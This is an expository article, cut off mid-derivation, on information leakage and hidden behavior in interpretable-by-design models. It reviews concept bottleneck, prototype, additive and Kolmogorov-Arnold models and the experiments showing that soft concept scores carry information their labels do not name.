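# Information leakage and hidden behavior in interpretable-by-design models

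## Four kinds of interpretable-by-design model, and what leakage means

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine learning model built so that a person can see how it reaches an answer without a separate explanation method. Most neural networks lack this property and are called black boxes. For example, a network that grades X-rays uses millions of unnamed numerical weights to turn pixels into a grade. To find out why it gave a certain grade, someone has to run a second tool on it, and that tool's explanation may be wrong. Interpretable-by-design models restrict the form of the model, for example by computing every decision from a short list of named attributes.

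How much the restriction helps a person understand the model depends on the architecture. In concept bottleneck models and prototype networks, an ordinary neural network still does most of the computation beneath a readable layer. In neural additive models, a person can plot every component. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks also consist of curves that a person can plot, but the curves feed into one another, so the whole network may be hard to follow even when each curve is easy to understand. In all four, a readable part can carry information or take part in behavior that its label doesn't indicate.

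### The four architectures

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. The encoder g turns the raw input x into scores for a fixed list of concepts, which are human-named attributes such as "black wings" or "bone spur". The head f turns those scores into the answer y:

y = f(g(x))

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. They used it to grade knee arthritis from X-rays through 10 clinical concepts and to tell 200 bird species apart through 112 attributes. The encoder is an ordinary image network that people can't read. They can read the concept scores, and also the head if it is simple enough. The bird model's head was a single linear layer, so a reader can look up how much each attribute counts towards each species. The knee model's head was a small three-layer neural network, so only the concept scores are readable.

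A prototype network compares the input with stored examples. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced, an ordinary convolutional network turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the picture. The model also holds a set of prototypes, ten for each bird species, and each prototype p is a stored feature vector of the same kind. Its similarity to the photograph is

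s = max over patches z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

where ‖z − p‖ is the distance between patch and prototype and ε is a small constant. The closer the best-matching patch, the higher the score. For one clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The score for a species is then a weighted sum of all the similarities. During training, the developers replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so that they have a picture to show for it. *This looks like what?* (2025) lists the reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. A reader can check the linear layer on paper. Whether a prototype means what its picture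 suggests is harder to check, because the unreadable network computes the distances.

Neural additive models drop the shared encoder. They are for tables of data, where each input feature is already a number with a name, such as age or income. The prediction is a sum of one-feature terms:

link(expected y) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

Here β is a constant, and the link is a fixed function, such as one that converts a probability to a scale on which adding makes sense. Each f is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, used a small ordinary neural network for each curve. Each network takes one number and returns one, so a plot shows everything it does, and they call the plots an "exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. The loss in accuracy varied. On deaths in intensive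 care, the additive model scored 0.830 against 0.832 for an unrestricted deep network (higher is better), while on Californian house prices its error was 0.562 against 0.492. Agarwal and colleagues add in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if the features are. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge more caution than that, because quite different sets of curves can fit the same data about equally well.

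A Kolmogorov-Arnold network stacks one-variable curves in layers. The name comes from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, by which one can build any continuous function of several variables out of sums and compositions of continuous functions of one variable. An ordinary network has a single number, a weight, on each connection. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network has an edge function there, a learned one-variable curve, and Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network*, describe these curves as splines, smooth curves pieced together from simpler ones. With two layers the formula is

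y = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

There is no ordinary neural network underneath, and a person can plot every φ and every Φ, but the intermediate sums have no names. Multiplication is a small example of the difficulty this causes. Because x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, a network can multiply two inputs with four straight lines and two parabolas, none of which looks like a product. A reader can work this out by hand for two inputs, but it is much harder for fifty inputs and three layers.

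### The case for reading the model itself

The argument for building such models predates the present form of three of the four architectures. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objected to training a black box and then fitting a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box, so the second model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when.

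An explanation model can match the original model's predictions, even perfectly, and still be wrong about how the original makes them. Rudin gave the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions quite well with a rule about race, although the original does not use race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the computation. Rudin expected that people would find bias and data errors more easily in such a model, and would have one model to troubleshoot instead of two. She also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess the risk of rearrest, needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based on age and number of past crimes was about as accurate on data from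 Broward County, Florida.

Rudin therefore suggested a possible mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to show that no such model exists.

Rudin gives the example of radiology researchers who found that their network was picking up the word "portable" on X-ray images, which reflected the machine used rather than the patient's anatomy. She wrote that with an interpretable model the problem would never have gone unnoticed. This is plausible for a short list of rules, where the word would have to appear as a condition. It is far less certain for a model with an image network at the bottom, because the type of machine could influence a score labeled "bone spur" without appearing on the list of concepts. Rudin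 counted prototype networks and additive models as interpretable, but she also held that interpretability is a spectrum, from fully transparent models to those with only light constraints on their form.

The current claim for concept bottleneck models is narrower. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe "selective interpretability", meaning that the reasoning is transparent at the level of concepts even though the feature extraction beneath stays complex. They name explanation, correction by users and structured debugging as the advantages. Structured debugging means checking whether a wrong answer arose because the encoder detected the wrong concepts or because the head reasoned badly from the right ones. An auditor would want all of these advantages, but Knab and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on the concepts containing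 everything in the input that bears on the answer, and on the concept scores containing no more than the concepts.

### Soft scores, hard concepts and three ways to train

A concept is either true of a bird or not, but encoders produce numbers. If the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.83 and passes that number on, the head receives a soft score. If the model rounds the probability first, the head receives a hard concept, and 0.83 and 0.97 both become "yes". Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number that the probability is computed from (1.59 for a probability of 0.83). Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed use some kind of soft value, partly because training by small adjustments works better with smooth quantities than with yes-or-no values.

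The other choice is how to train the two halves. Koh and colleagues compared three regimes.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts, and the head separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The head is therefore trained only on an annotator's definite values for "bone spur". When the finished model runs, the head instead receives whatever the encoder produces, such as 0.7.

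In sequential training, developers train the encoder, freeze it, and then train the head on its scores. If the encoder tends to give 0.7 to clear cases of bone spur, the head can adapt to that.

Joint training fits both halves at once, by minimizing

(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts)

The concept weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. Suppose that some change to the encoder would lower the answer error by 0.05 and raise the concept error by 0.2. With λ = 1 the total goes up by 0.15, and training avoids the change. With λ = 0.01 the total goes down by 0.048, and training makes it. At λ = 0 nothing holds the scores to their names and the model is an ordinary network. A very large λ brings joint training close to the sequential regime. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds, and obtained these errors on held-out data:

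| Training | Encoder learns from | Head learns from | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concepts | true concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | true concepts | encoder's scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | true concepts and answers | encoder's scores | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | answers | its own features | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not hurt performance. On the bird data, only joint training came close to the ordinary network's performance, and joint training is also the method that allows the final prediction task to reshape the concepts. The usual check, concept error, showed no harm: the joint model got 3.1% of the concepts wrong, against 3.4% for the other two. Concept error therefore did not reveal any change that joint training had made to the concept scores.

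An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value to see how the answer changes. For example, a head might compute a knee grade as 0.4 + 1.5 × (bone spur) + 1.0 × (narrow joint). The encoder gives 0.8 for the spur and 0.1 for the joint, so the grade is 1.7. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artifact and sets its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.5. Because the intervention changes only the model's score, it shows how the head uses that score but not whether spurs cause arthritis.

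When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays, fixing two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained on the same X-rays with λ = 0.01, replacing the concept scores with the true values made the answers slightly worse. If the head had been using the concepts as named, better concepts should have helped. Koh and colleagues attributed the failure to scores that did not line up well with the true concepts.

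### Entropy and mutual information

To say how much more a score carries than its name, one needs a unit, and information theory supplies the bit. The entropy of a variable Z measures how uncertain one is before learning its value:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess. If a bird is equally likely to be any of four species, its species has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two fair coin flips.

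Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

I(Z; W) = H(Z) − H(Z | W)

where H(Z | W) is the entropy of Z that remains, on average, once W is known. Suppose that two of the four species have black wings. Learning whether a bird has black wings cuts four candidates to two, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains out of 2, and the mutual information between wing color and species is 1 bit.

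Now suppose an encoder gives "black wings" a soft score of 0.95 for every bird of species A, 0.80 for species B, 0.20 for species C and 0.05 for species D. Only A and B have black wings, so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect after rounding. But each species has a different score, so the exact score identifies the species. The mutual information between score and species is 2 bits, twice what wing color alone could provide.

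### Leakage

The additional bit is leakage, which is information in a concept's representation that the head can use but the concept's true value does not contain. A person reading the display sees "black wings: yes" for both A and B, but the head receives 0.95 and 0.80 and can tell them apart. Random noise in the fourth decimal is also absent from the concept's true value, but it isn't leakage because it doesn't help the head predict the answer.

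Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage similarly. They compare the mutual information of the learned scores with that of the true concepts, and base numerical measures of leakage on the difference. They distinguish two cases. In concepts-task leakage, a concept's score contains extra information about the answer, as with the four birds. In interconcept leakage, the score for one concept contains extra information about another, as when the score for "black wings" also contains information about the beak.

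In their main example, a model recommends treatment for cancer patients from a local biopsy, using concepts that pathologists routinely read from such samples, such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list covers. Such a list is called an incomplete concept set because it lacks some of the information needed to predict the answer. If anything in the input correlates with spread, training can lower the model's error by encoding that information in the tumor grade score. The bottleneck does not prevent this, because it forces information to pass through the concept scores but does not limit what information those scores carry.

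*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gave an early demonstration of leakage. It reduced the concept layer to a single concept and compared a jointly trained model with an oracle, a head that received the concept's true value. The joint model's error was far lower than the oracle's, while independent and sequential models performed about as well as the oracle. The setting is artificial, but a joint model that passed on only the concept could hardly have beaten the oracle, so the extra accuracy had to come from something else in the score.

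Two other problems go by similar names. A privacy leak lets an outsider recover facts about people in the training data, such as one patient's diagnosis. Test data leaks into training when the model learns from the examples used to measure its accuracy, or from close copies of them, for instance when scans of one patient end up in both the training and test sets. This inflates the measured accuracy. The accuracy a model gains from concept leakage usually holds up on new inputs of the same kind, but the account of where it comes from is false. The biopsy model could have any one of these three problems without the other two.

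### Hidden behavior

Hidden behavior is anything the model does on some inputs that a reader of its displayed components would not expect. This definition applies to all four architectures, whereas leakage in the strict sense requires concept scores. An additive model has no concept scores, but one of its curves may change sharply in a range where the training data had only a few patients, and someone who skims the plots will miss it. In a prototype network, the similarity score may depend on something a reader would not think of when looking at the displayed patch.

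Most hidden behavior is probably unintended. Knab and colleagues describe an encoder that associates grass with the concept "outdoors" because outdoor photographs so often contain grass. The developers may never discover such an association. But someone with access to the training data or the weights can also plant a behavior, making the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Parisini and colleagues note recent findings that leakage can make such planting easier. A large and varied test set has some chance of exposing accidental behavior, which comes from regularities in the data. Planted behavior calls for a different search because it may depend on a pattern that occurs in no test set.

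In a concept bottleneck model, behavior can stay hidden behind a correct list of concepts only if the model has leakage or a side channel, which is a path by which unnamed features reach the head without passing through a named concept. Suppose two photographs have the same true concepts, and the encoder gets every concept right on both. If the head receives only hard concepts, its inputs are identical and it must give identical answers. If the model answers differently, some difference between the photographs must have reached the head, either inside the concept scores, which is leakage, or along a side channel. The grass example requires neither, because the displayed concept is wrong. The model displays "outdoors: yes" for a room with artificial turf, and anyone who compares the display with the picture can see the mistake.

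Leakage by itself is not misbehavior, though. Whether a cancer has spread is medically relevant, and a recommendation that uses this information may well be better than one that does not. Parisini and colleagues point out that interconcept leakage can even correct errors, since it gives the head a second source for a concept that the encoder got wrong. The harm is to the person who relies on the labels. A clinician who corrects the tumor grade in the biopsy model also overwrites any information about metastases in the score, and the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to tumor grade.

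## How a soft concept score carries information its name does not mention

The smallest case of leakage needs one named concept and one unnamed attribute. In this constructed example, c is 1 if a bird has black wings and 0 if it does not, and h is 1 if the bird is male and 0 if it is female. Each is true of half the birds, and the two are independent, so wing color tells nothing about sex. The answer to predict is h. The concept list happens to cover wing color twice, and the encoder produces two scores for it:

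s₁ = 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1h

s₂ = 0.1 + 0.7c

| Black wings (c) | Male (h) | s₁ | s₂ | s₁ − s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both scores round to the correct wing color for every bird, so concept accuracy is 100%. A head that received only the true wing color could only guess the sex. But s₁ − s₂ equals 0.1h, so a linear head with weights of 10 on s₁ and −10 on s₂ predicts the sex correctly every time.

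Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the condition for concepts-task leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is a concept's learned representation, C its true value and Y the answer. For s₁ the left side is 1 bit, because its four values identify both wing color and sex, and the right side is 0. For s₂ both sides are 0, but the linear head still needs it. As s₁ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the sex alternates between female and male, so a single cut-off on s₁ gets at most three of the four cases right. Subtracting s₂ from s₁ removes the wing color and leaves the sex. A score with no leakage of its own can thus help the head use the leakage in another score.

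Someone inspecting this head would see opposite weights on two scores for the same attribute and might correctly conclude that wing color cancels out, but the display would not show that the head uses sex instead. If they replace both scores with the true wing color, or round them, the difference is always 0 and the model classifies every bird as female. Concept lists do contain near-duplicates like these. Espinosa Zarlenga mentions "black" and "dark color", where the first implies the second.

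### Predicting odd and even from two irrelevant concepts

Trained encoders produce scores like s₁ without anyone writing h into a formula. This seems to happen even without joint training, the most obvious cause. In the one-concept experiment of *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, which used knee X-rays, the paper's figures show sequential models beating the true value on nine of the ten concepts, although they seemed to do only about as well as the true concepts. Their errors were lower by 0.02 to 0.09.

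In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested sequential training on a task where any leakage would be obvious. They took equal numbers of odd and even digits from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but left out all 4s and 5s from both training and testing. The task was to predict parity (whether a digit is odd or even), and the only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every image, so their true values contain no information about parity. They trained a small encoder on these labels, then trained a head to predict parity from the encoder's two probabilities. The head was right 69% of the time, while they had expected 50%.

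A head needs at least 0.11 bits of information to predict a label split 50/50 with 69% accuracy (1 bit minus 0.89 bits, the entropy of an error that occurs 31% of the time). The two scores must therefore have contained at least that much information about parity, even though their names don't refer to any digit in the data.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with the digits 3 and 4. They replaced the neural head with a nearest-neighbor rule so that the result would not depend on how well a head trained. The rule gives each image the majority answer among the three training images with the most similar scores. Accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

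They also ran a version with the 3s and 4s left in. In that version, the true concepts give the parity of about a fifth of the images, and guessing on the rest brings total accuracy to about 60%. Rounded scores gave 59.6% and soft scores 64.2%. The gain from soft scores was under five percentage points in this more ordinary setting, compared with almost seventeen when the concepts never occurred, so the well-known version of the experiment probably overstates how much a typical score leaks.

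### Distance from the decision surface

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result geometrically. An encoder splits the space of possible inputs into a region where the concept holds and a region where it does not, and the boundary between the two is the decision surface. In the simplest encoder, with a single layer, the score is

s = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, w·x is a weighted sum of those numbers, and b is a constant. The surface is the set of inputs where w·x + b = 0, and an input's distance from it, counted as negative on one side, is (w·x + b)/‖w‖. Since σ rises with its argument, each distance gives a different score, and anyone who knows w and b can calculate the distance from the score. Rounding the score leaves only which side of the surface the input is on, while the soft score also preserves the input's position along the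 direction w and information about anything else that varies along it.

Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, in four clusters around (−1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The concept is false for the lower two clusters and true for the upper two, while the answers are 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the same order, so the concept is useless for predicting the answer. If the encoder's boundary is the horizontal line through the origin, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, the centers of the clusters get scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. As with s₁, the answer alternates as the score rises, here because two of the clusters lie further from the line than the other two. When Lockhart and colleagues trained encoders on such data, accuracy was 49.5% with rounded scores and 85.6% with soft scores.

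For the digits, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component, the direction in the space of pixel values along which the images vary most. An image's position along this direction is one number, and that number alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. It had correlations of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5". The head therefore received two noisy versions of this number through the scores, and could use them to tell odd digits from even ones.

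Mahinpei and colleagues write that soft scores "unavoidably" encode the distribution of the data, but how much they encode depends a good deal on how the encoder is built. In another of their experiments, the input has only two features, and three mutually exclusive concepts divide the data. A model given the true concepts got 74.5% of the answers right, and one given the features themselves got 99.3%. With unbounded numbers as concept scores, the head reached 95.9%. It could come this close because three scores for mutually exclusive concepts have room for two independent numbers, as many as the input has. When they passed the scores through σ, accuracy fell to 89.5%. In principle σ loses no information, but it squeezes large distances into a narrow band near 0 or 1, which evidently made them harder for the head to use.

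The concepts, the data and the answers were the same in both versions, so the difference between 95.9% and 89.5% is no evidence of how the concepts relate to the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues give a medical example. Even if the predicted probability of "increased tremors" is a good predictor of Parkinson's disease, increased tremors themselves may not be strongly correlated with Parkinson's in the data. The score may be useful because it reflects something else about the patients that varies with their distance from the "tremor" boundary.

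### A missing concept

The parity experiment uses irrelevant concepts, but more often a concept list is relevant and incomplete, as with the cancer treatment model that had no concept for spread. Mahinpei and colleagues built a small artificial version of this problem, where one can calculate what a bottleneck could achieve without leakage. They drew three independent random numbers x, y and z for each case and gave the model seven mixed-up functions of them as input. The answer is "yes" if at least two of the three numbers are positive, and the three natural concepts are "x is positive", "y is positive" and "z is positive".

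They then trained a joint model with only the concepts for x and y. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, for which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A network that received the true signs of x and y scored 0.875. No model could do better from those two facts, because in half of all cases the signs disagree and the answer depends entirely on z. The joint model scored 0.999. (In terms of accuracy, the limit is 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues put it at about 83% in their appendix, which seems to be a slip, since their own network reached 75% from the true signs.)

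The model could encode z only in its two scores. To find out which scores carried information about z, Mahinpei and colleagues tested how well each one alone predicts the sign of z. A score that contained information only about its own concept would have an AUC of about 0.5.

| Scores in the bottleneck | z from the x score | z from the y score | z from the third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 |
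| x and y only | 0.75 | 0.74 | none |
| x, y and one without a name | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

Even with a complete list of concepts, the scores for x and y carried information about z, although the three are independent and z had its own score. Leaving z off the list made this worse. In the last row, the model also has a spare score that can represent whatever the named concepts leave out. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that this score does not reliably align with the missing concept, but their figure for it is hard to interpret. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, with the ranking reversed, so a spread of 0.4 around 0.4 suggests that the spare score did capture z in some runs. The figures for x and y are firmer evidence that adding a spare score does not prevent leakage, since both scores still carried information about z.

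In the trained models, the leak also made the concept x appear more important than it is, although x, y and z count equally by construction.

### Random concepts

If a score is useful because it gives the input's position along some direction, the concept behind it does not have to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with randomly generated concepts on images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. For each concept, they gave every pixel a random coefficient between 0 and 1, added up the weighted pixel values of an image, and labeled the concept true if the sum fell below a random threshold. They then trained models to predict whether each digit was odd or even from either the concepts' yes-or-no values or an encoder's soft scores for them.

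| Number of random concepts | Parity from yes-or-no values | Parity from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99%. The leakage in this table is the gap between the columns, which grows from 3.4 percentage points with one concept to 14.1 with a hundred. The rise in the yes-or-no column is not leakage in the strict sense, because the concepts' own values contain the information. It probably occurs partly because all the coefficients are positive, so each concept partly measures how much ink the digit contains, and a 1 usually contains less than a 0. Still, 78% accuracy from a hundred hard concepts is not evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

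These were small networks and simple images, but the argument extends to larger models whose concept scores are linear functions of an image network's output. Suppose the network summarizes each picture as d numbers. A score that is a random weighted sum of those numbers gives one equation in d unknowns, and d such equations are generally enough to solve for all of them. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states a version of this as a formal proposition: if a linear model can separate the classes using the d numbers, then with high probability a linear model can also separate them using random concept scores, once there are on the order of d scores. A long list of soft concepts can therefore give good accuracy whatever the developers name them.

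### Uncorrelated scores

One way to try to stop scores from carrying each other's information is to force them to be uncorrelated. Concept whitening, a method that Mahinpei and colleagues examined, transforms the encoder's outputs so that no two of them correlate, then rotates them so that each named concept lines up with one output.

In the constructed example, decorrelating the scores makes the hidden information easier to use. The scores s₁ and s₂ have a correlation of 0.99. Replacing s₁ with s₁ − s₂ and keeping s₂ gives two uncorrelated numbers, and the head can read the bird's sex directly from one of them. Adding s₂ back recovers s₁, so the pair contains the same information as before. No reversible transformation can remove information from the scores as a whole.

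Two scores can be dependent even if their correlation is zero, because correlation measures only how well a straight line describes their relation. For example, if a number t is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with t² is zero, but t determines t², and their mutual information is 0.92 bits.

Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened model to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one output with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" for the rest of the model to learn. They reported a run that passed all three purity checks proposed for the method; most runs failed at least one. When they trained a small network on a single output, it could predict any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy, whichever output they used. Always answering "no" would be about 83% accurate. Part of the reason is that each output in this model is a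 small grid of numbers, one for each area of the image. The purity checks reduce the grid to one number, but the later layers receive all of it. In the final layer, "is a 1" had a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" had 0.056, although the two matter equally to the answer.

### Correct scores from the wrong part of the image

Other work examines which pixels the encoder uses to produce a score, rather than what the score contains. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* did this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output. Its main method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image such as noise, changes it step by step into the real photograph, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. On bird photographs for which the models had predicted the concept correctly, the maps highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern"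 and missed the leg for "leg color".

The failure appeared in independently trained models as well as joint ones, so training the encoder on species labels cannot fully explain it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) adds that different concepts often had similar maps on the same photograph, and that a model could predict a concept about a body part the photograph did not show.

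Saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* shows only a handful of pictures and warns that existing saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used a more direct test in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* They blacked out the area around one body part and recorded how much each concept score changed. If the encoder bases "tail color" on the tail, covering the tail should change that score a lot and covering the head should hardly change it.

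On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part changed a concept score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. Covering the tail often left the prediction of tail color unchanged, because the encoder could predict it from the body or head. Filling the area with average pixel values gave similar results to using a black patch, which is unnatural and could disturb any network. The failure was milder in photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons. Covering the relevant object changed the score by 0.144 on average, compared with 0.095 for an unrelated one.

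Raman and colleagues also give a bound on how accurate such indirect prediction can be. Suppose that the model knows some other concepts perfectly, and that s facts about them serve as clues to the concept in question. Each clue applies with a probability of at least β, and when it applies, it is wrong at most a fraction α of the time. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

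α + (1 − β)^s

With ten clues, each applying to 30% of birds and wrong 5% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. An encoder could therefore get tail color right on about 92% of photographs without using any pixels from the tail. The proof multiplies the chances that the clues apply, which assumes they are independent, and the attributes of real birds seldom are. But it shows why high concept accuracy is poor evidence that the encoder uses the right part of the picture.

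The architecture does not make this failure inevitable. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) trained models on synthetic pictures of three playing cards, with one concept for each card in the deck. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive saliency on the correct card. When certain cards always appeared together, the saliency maps for most concepts no longer picked out the correct card, although concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with varied combinations. Accuracy could not reveal the difference because any one of the three cards in those pictures was enough to identify the other two.

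More recent work on the bird photographs finds the same dependence on labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), models that learned from one list of attributes per species predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Models that learned from separate labels for each photograph relied more evenly on different parts of the body. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) used a model with a separate attention map for each body part. The maps pointed to the right part only 8.0% of the time without training on part locations, and 70.4% of the time with full training on them.

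Many newer models replace human annotation with a large pretrained model that labels the concepts in each image, but the problem remains. According to *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), such models often rely on visually unrelated regions. Raman and colleagues tested one on the birds and found almost no difference between covering the relevant part (0.053) and covering an unrelated one (0.052).

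### Two separate failures

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also worked on the masking study, cites the saliency maps, the parity experiment and the masking results together as reasons to doubt that accurate concepts make an effective bottleneck. All three support that doubt, but Raman and colleagues insist that leakage and reliance on the wrong region are different phenomena. Two hypothetical encoders for "black tail" show why.

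Encoder A uses only the pixels of the tail, as the concept's name suggests. It gives 0.8 for a glossy black tail and 0.9 for a matte one. Because gloss differs between species, the score leaks information about species beyond tail color. Encoder B uses only the pixels of the head and gives exactly 0 or 1. As long as black heads and black tails go together, its score matches the true tail color on every photograph, so by definition it leaks nothing, even though it never uses the tail.

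The two faults affect users differently. Replacing A's score with the true value discards the information about gloss, as with the tumor grade in the biopsy model. Replacing B's score changes nothing on an ordinary bird and corrects a real mistake on an unusual one. Rounding would remove the gloss information from A's score but leave B unchanged. On a bird with a black head and a white tail, A is still right, while B displays "black tail: yes". An attentive user can catch B's error by comparing the display with the picture, but the same comparison would not reveal A's leak.

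Tests for leakage can also miss concept scores that depend on the wrong part of an image. Raman and colleagues trained encoders of different depths on simple pictures of triangles and squares and applied two existing measures of how much concept scores reveal about other concepts. Both measures stayed low at every depth. Yet the deeper encoders were far more sensitive to changes outside the shape the concept described, and in the deepest ones such changes could move a score almost from one extreme to the other. Adding a direct path from the input to the answer, which other researchers had proposed to reduce leakage, did not reduce this sensitivity.

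In a real encoder the two faults can occur together, and a saliency map may not distinguish them. When the map for "wing pattern" covers the whole bird, the encoder may be predicting the wing pattern from the rest of the body, as B does with the tail. Or it may be detecting the wing pattern correctly and adding species information to the score.

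## Why training fills concept scores with extra information

Joint training minimizes the answer error plus λ times the concept error, and neither term measures leakage. Suppose an encoder adds species information to its score for "black wings". The concept error rises only by as much as the score moves away from the annotator's yes-or-no label, while the answer error falls whenever the extra information helps the head predict the answer. Training will therefore add such information wherever it lowers the answer error by more than λ times the rise in concept error.

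Parisini and colleagues tested four conditions that change this balance: weak concept supervision, a representation richer than the concept, an incomplete concept set, and a head too simple for the true rule. They measured leakage with their own information-based scores. Their simplest dataset is a table of numbers modeled on the x, y and z task of Mahinpei and colleagues, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers are positive. Two more, dSprites and 3dshapes, contain computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The others are the bird photographs and HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images with 18 visual attributes, where the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

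### Weak concept supervision

When λ is small, a large concept error adds little to the total. In one demonstration by Parisini and colleagues, the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already varied with the second concept and with the answer. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the answer's more than the concept's.

A model can predict every concept and answer correctly while its concept scores still carry extra information. On 3dshapes, two models with soft scores, trained at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both got 100% of the concepts and 100% of the answers right. Parisini and colleagues then gave each model's head the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a new head trained on true concepts from the start. The head from the λ = 0.1 model did equally well. The head from the λ = 0.01 model was 67 percentage points less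 accurate, so it had learned to rely on something other than the concepts.

Raising λ reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero that depended on the dataset and the type of score. Above a λ of about 10, training often went wrong. On the number table, only three of five runs exceeded 90% answer accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the soft-score models rose again to well above its minimum.

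Parisini and colleagues report the floor without deriving it, but a short calculation suggests why some leakage remains. Suppose the best estimate of a concept for some group of images is p, and the encoder shifts its score for that group by a small amount ε to help the head. The concept error is lowest at p, so near p it grows only with the square of the shift, by about ε²/(2p(1 − p)) for the usual logarithmic error. The answer error falls roughly in proportion to the shift, by bε. The total changes by

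λε²/(2p(1 − p)) − bε

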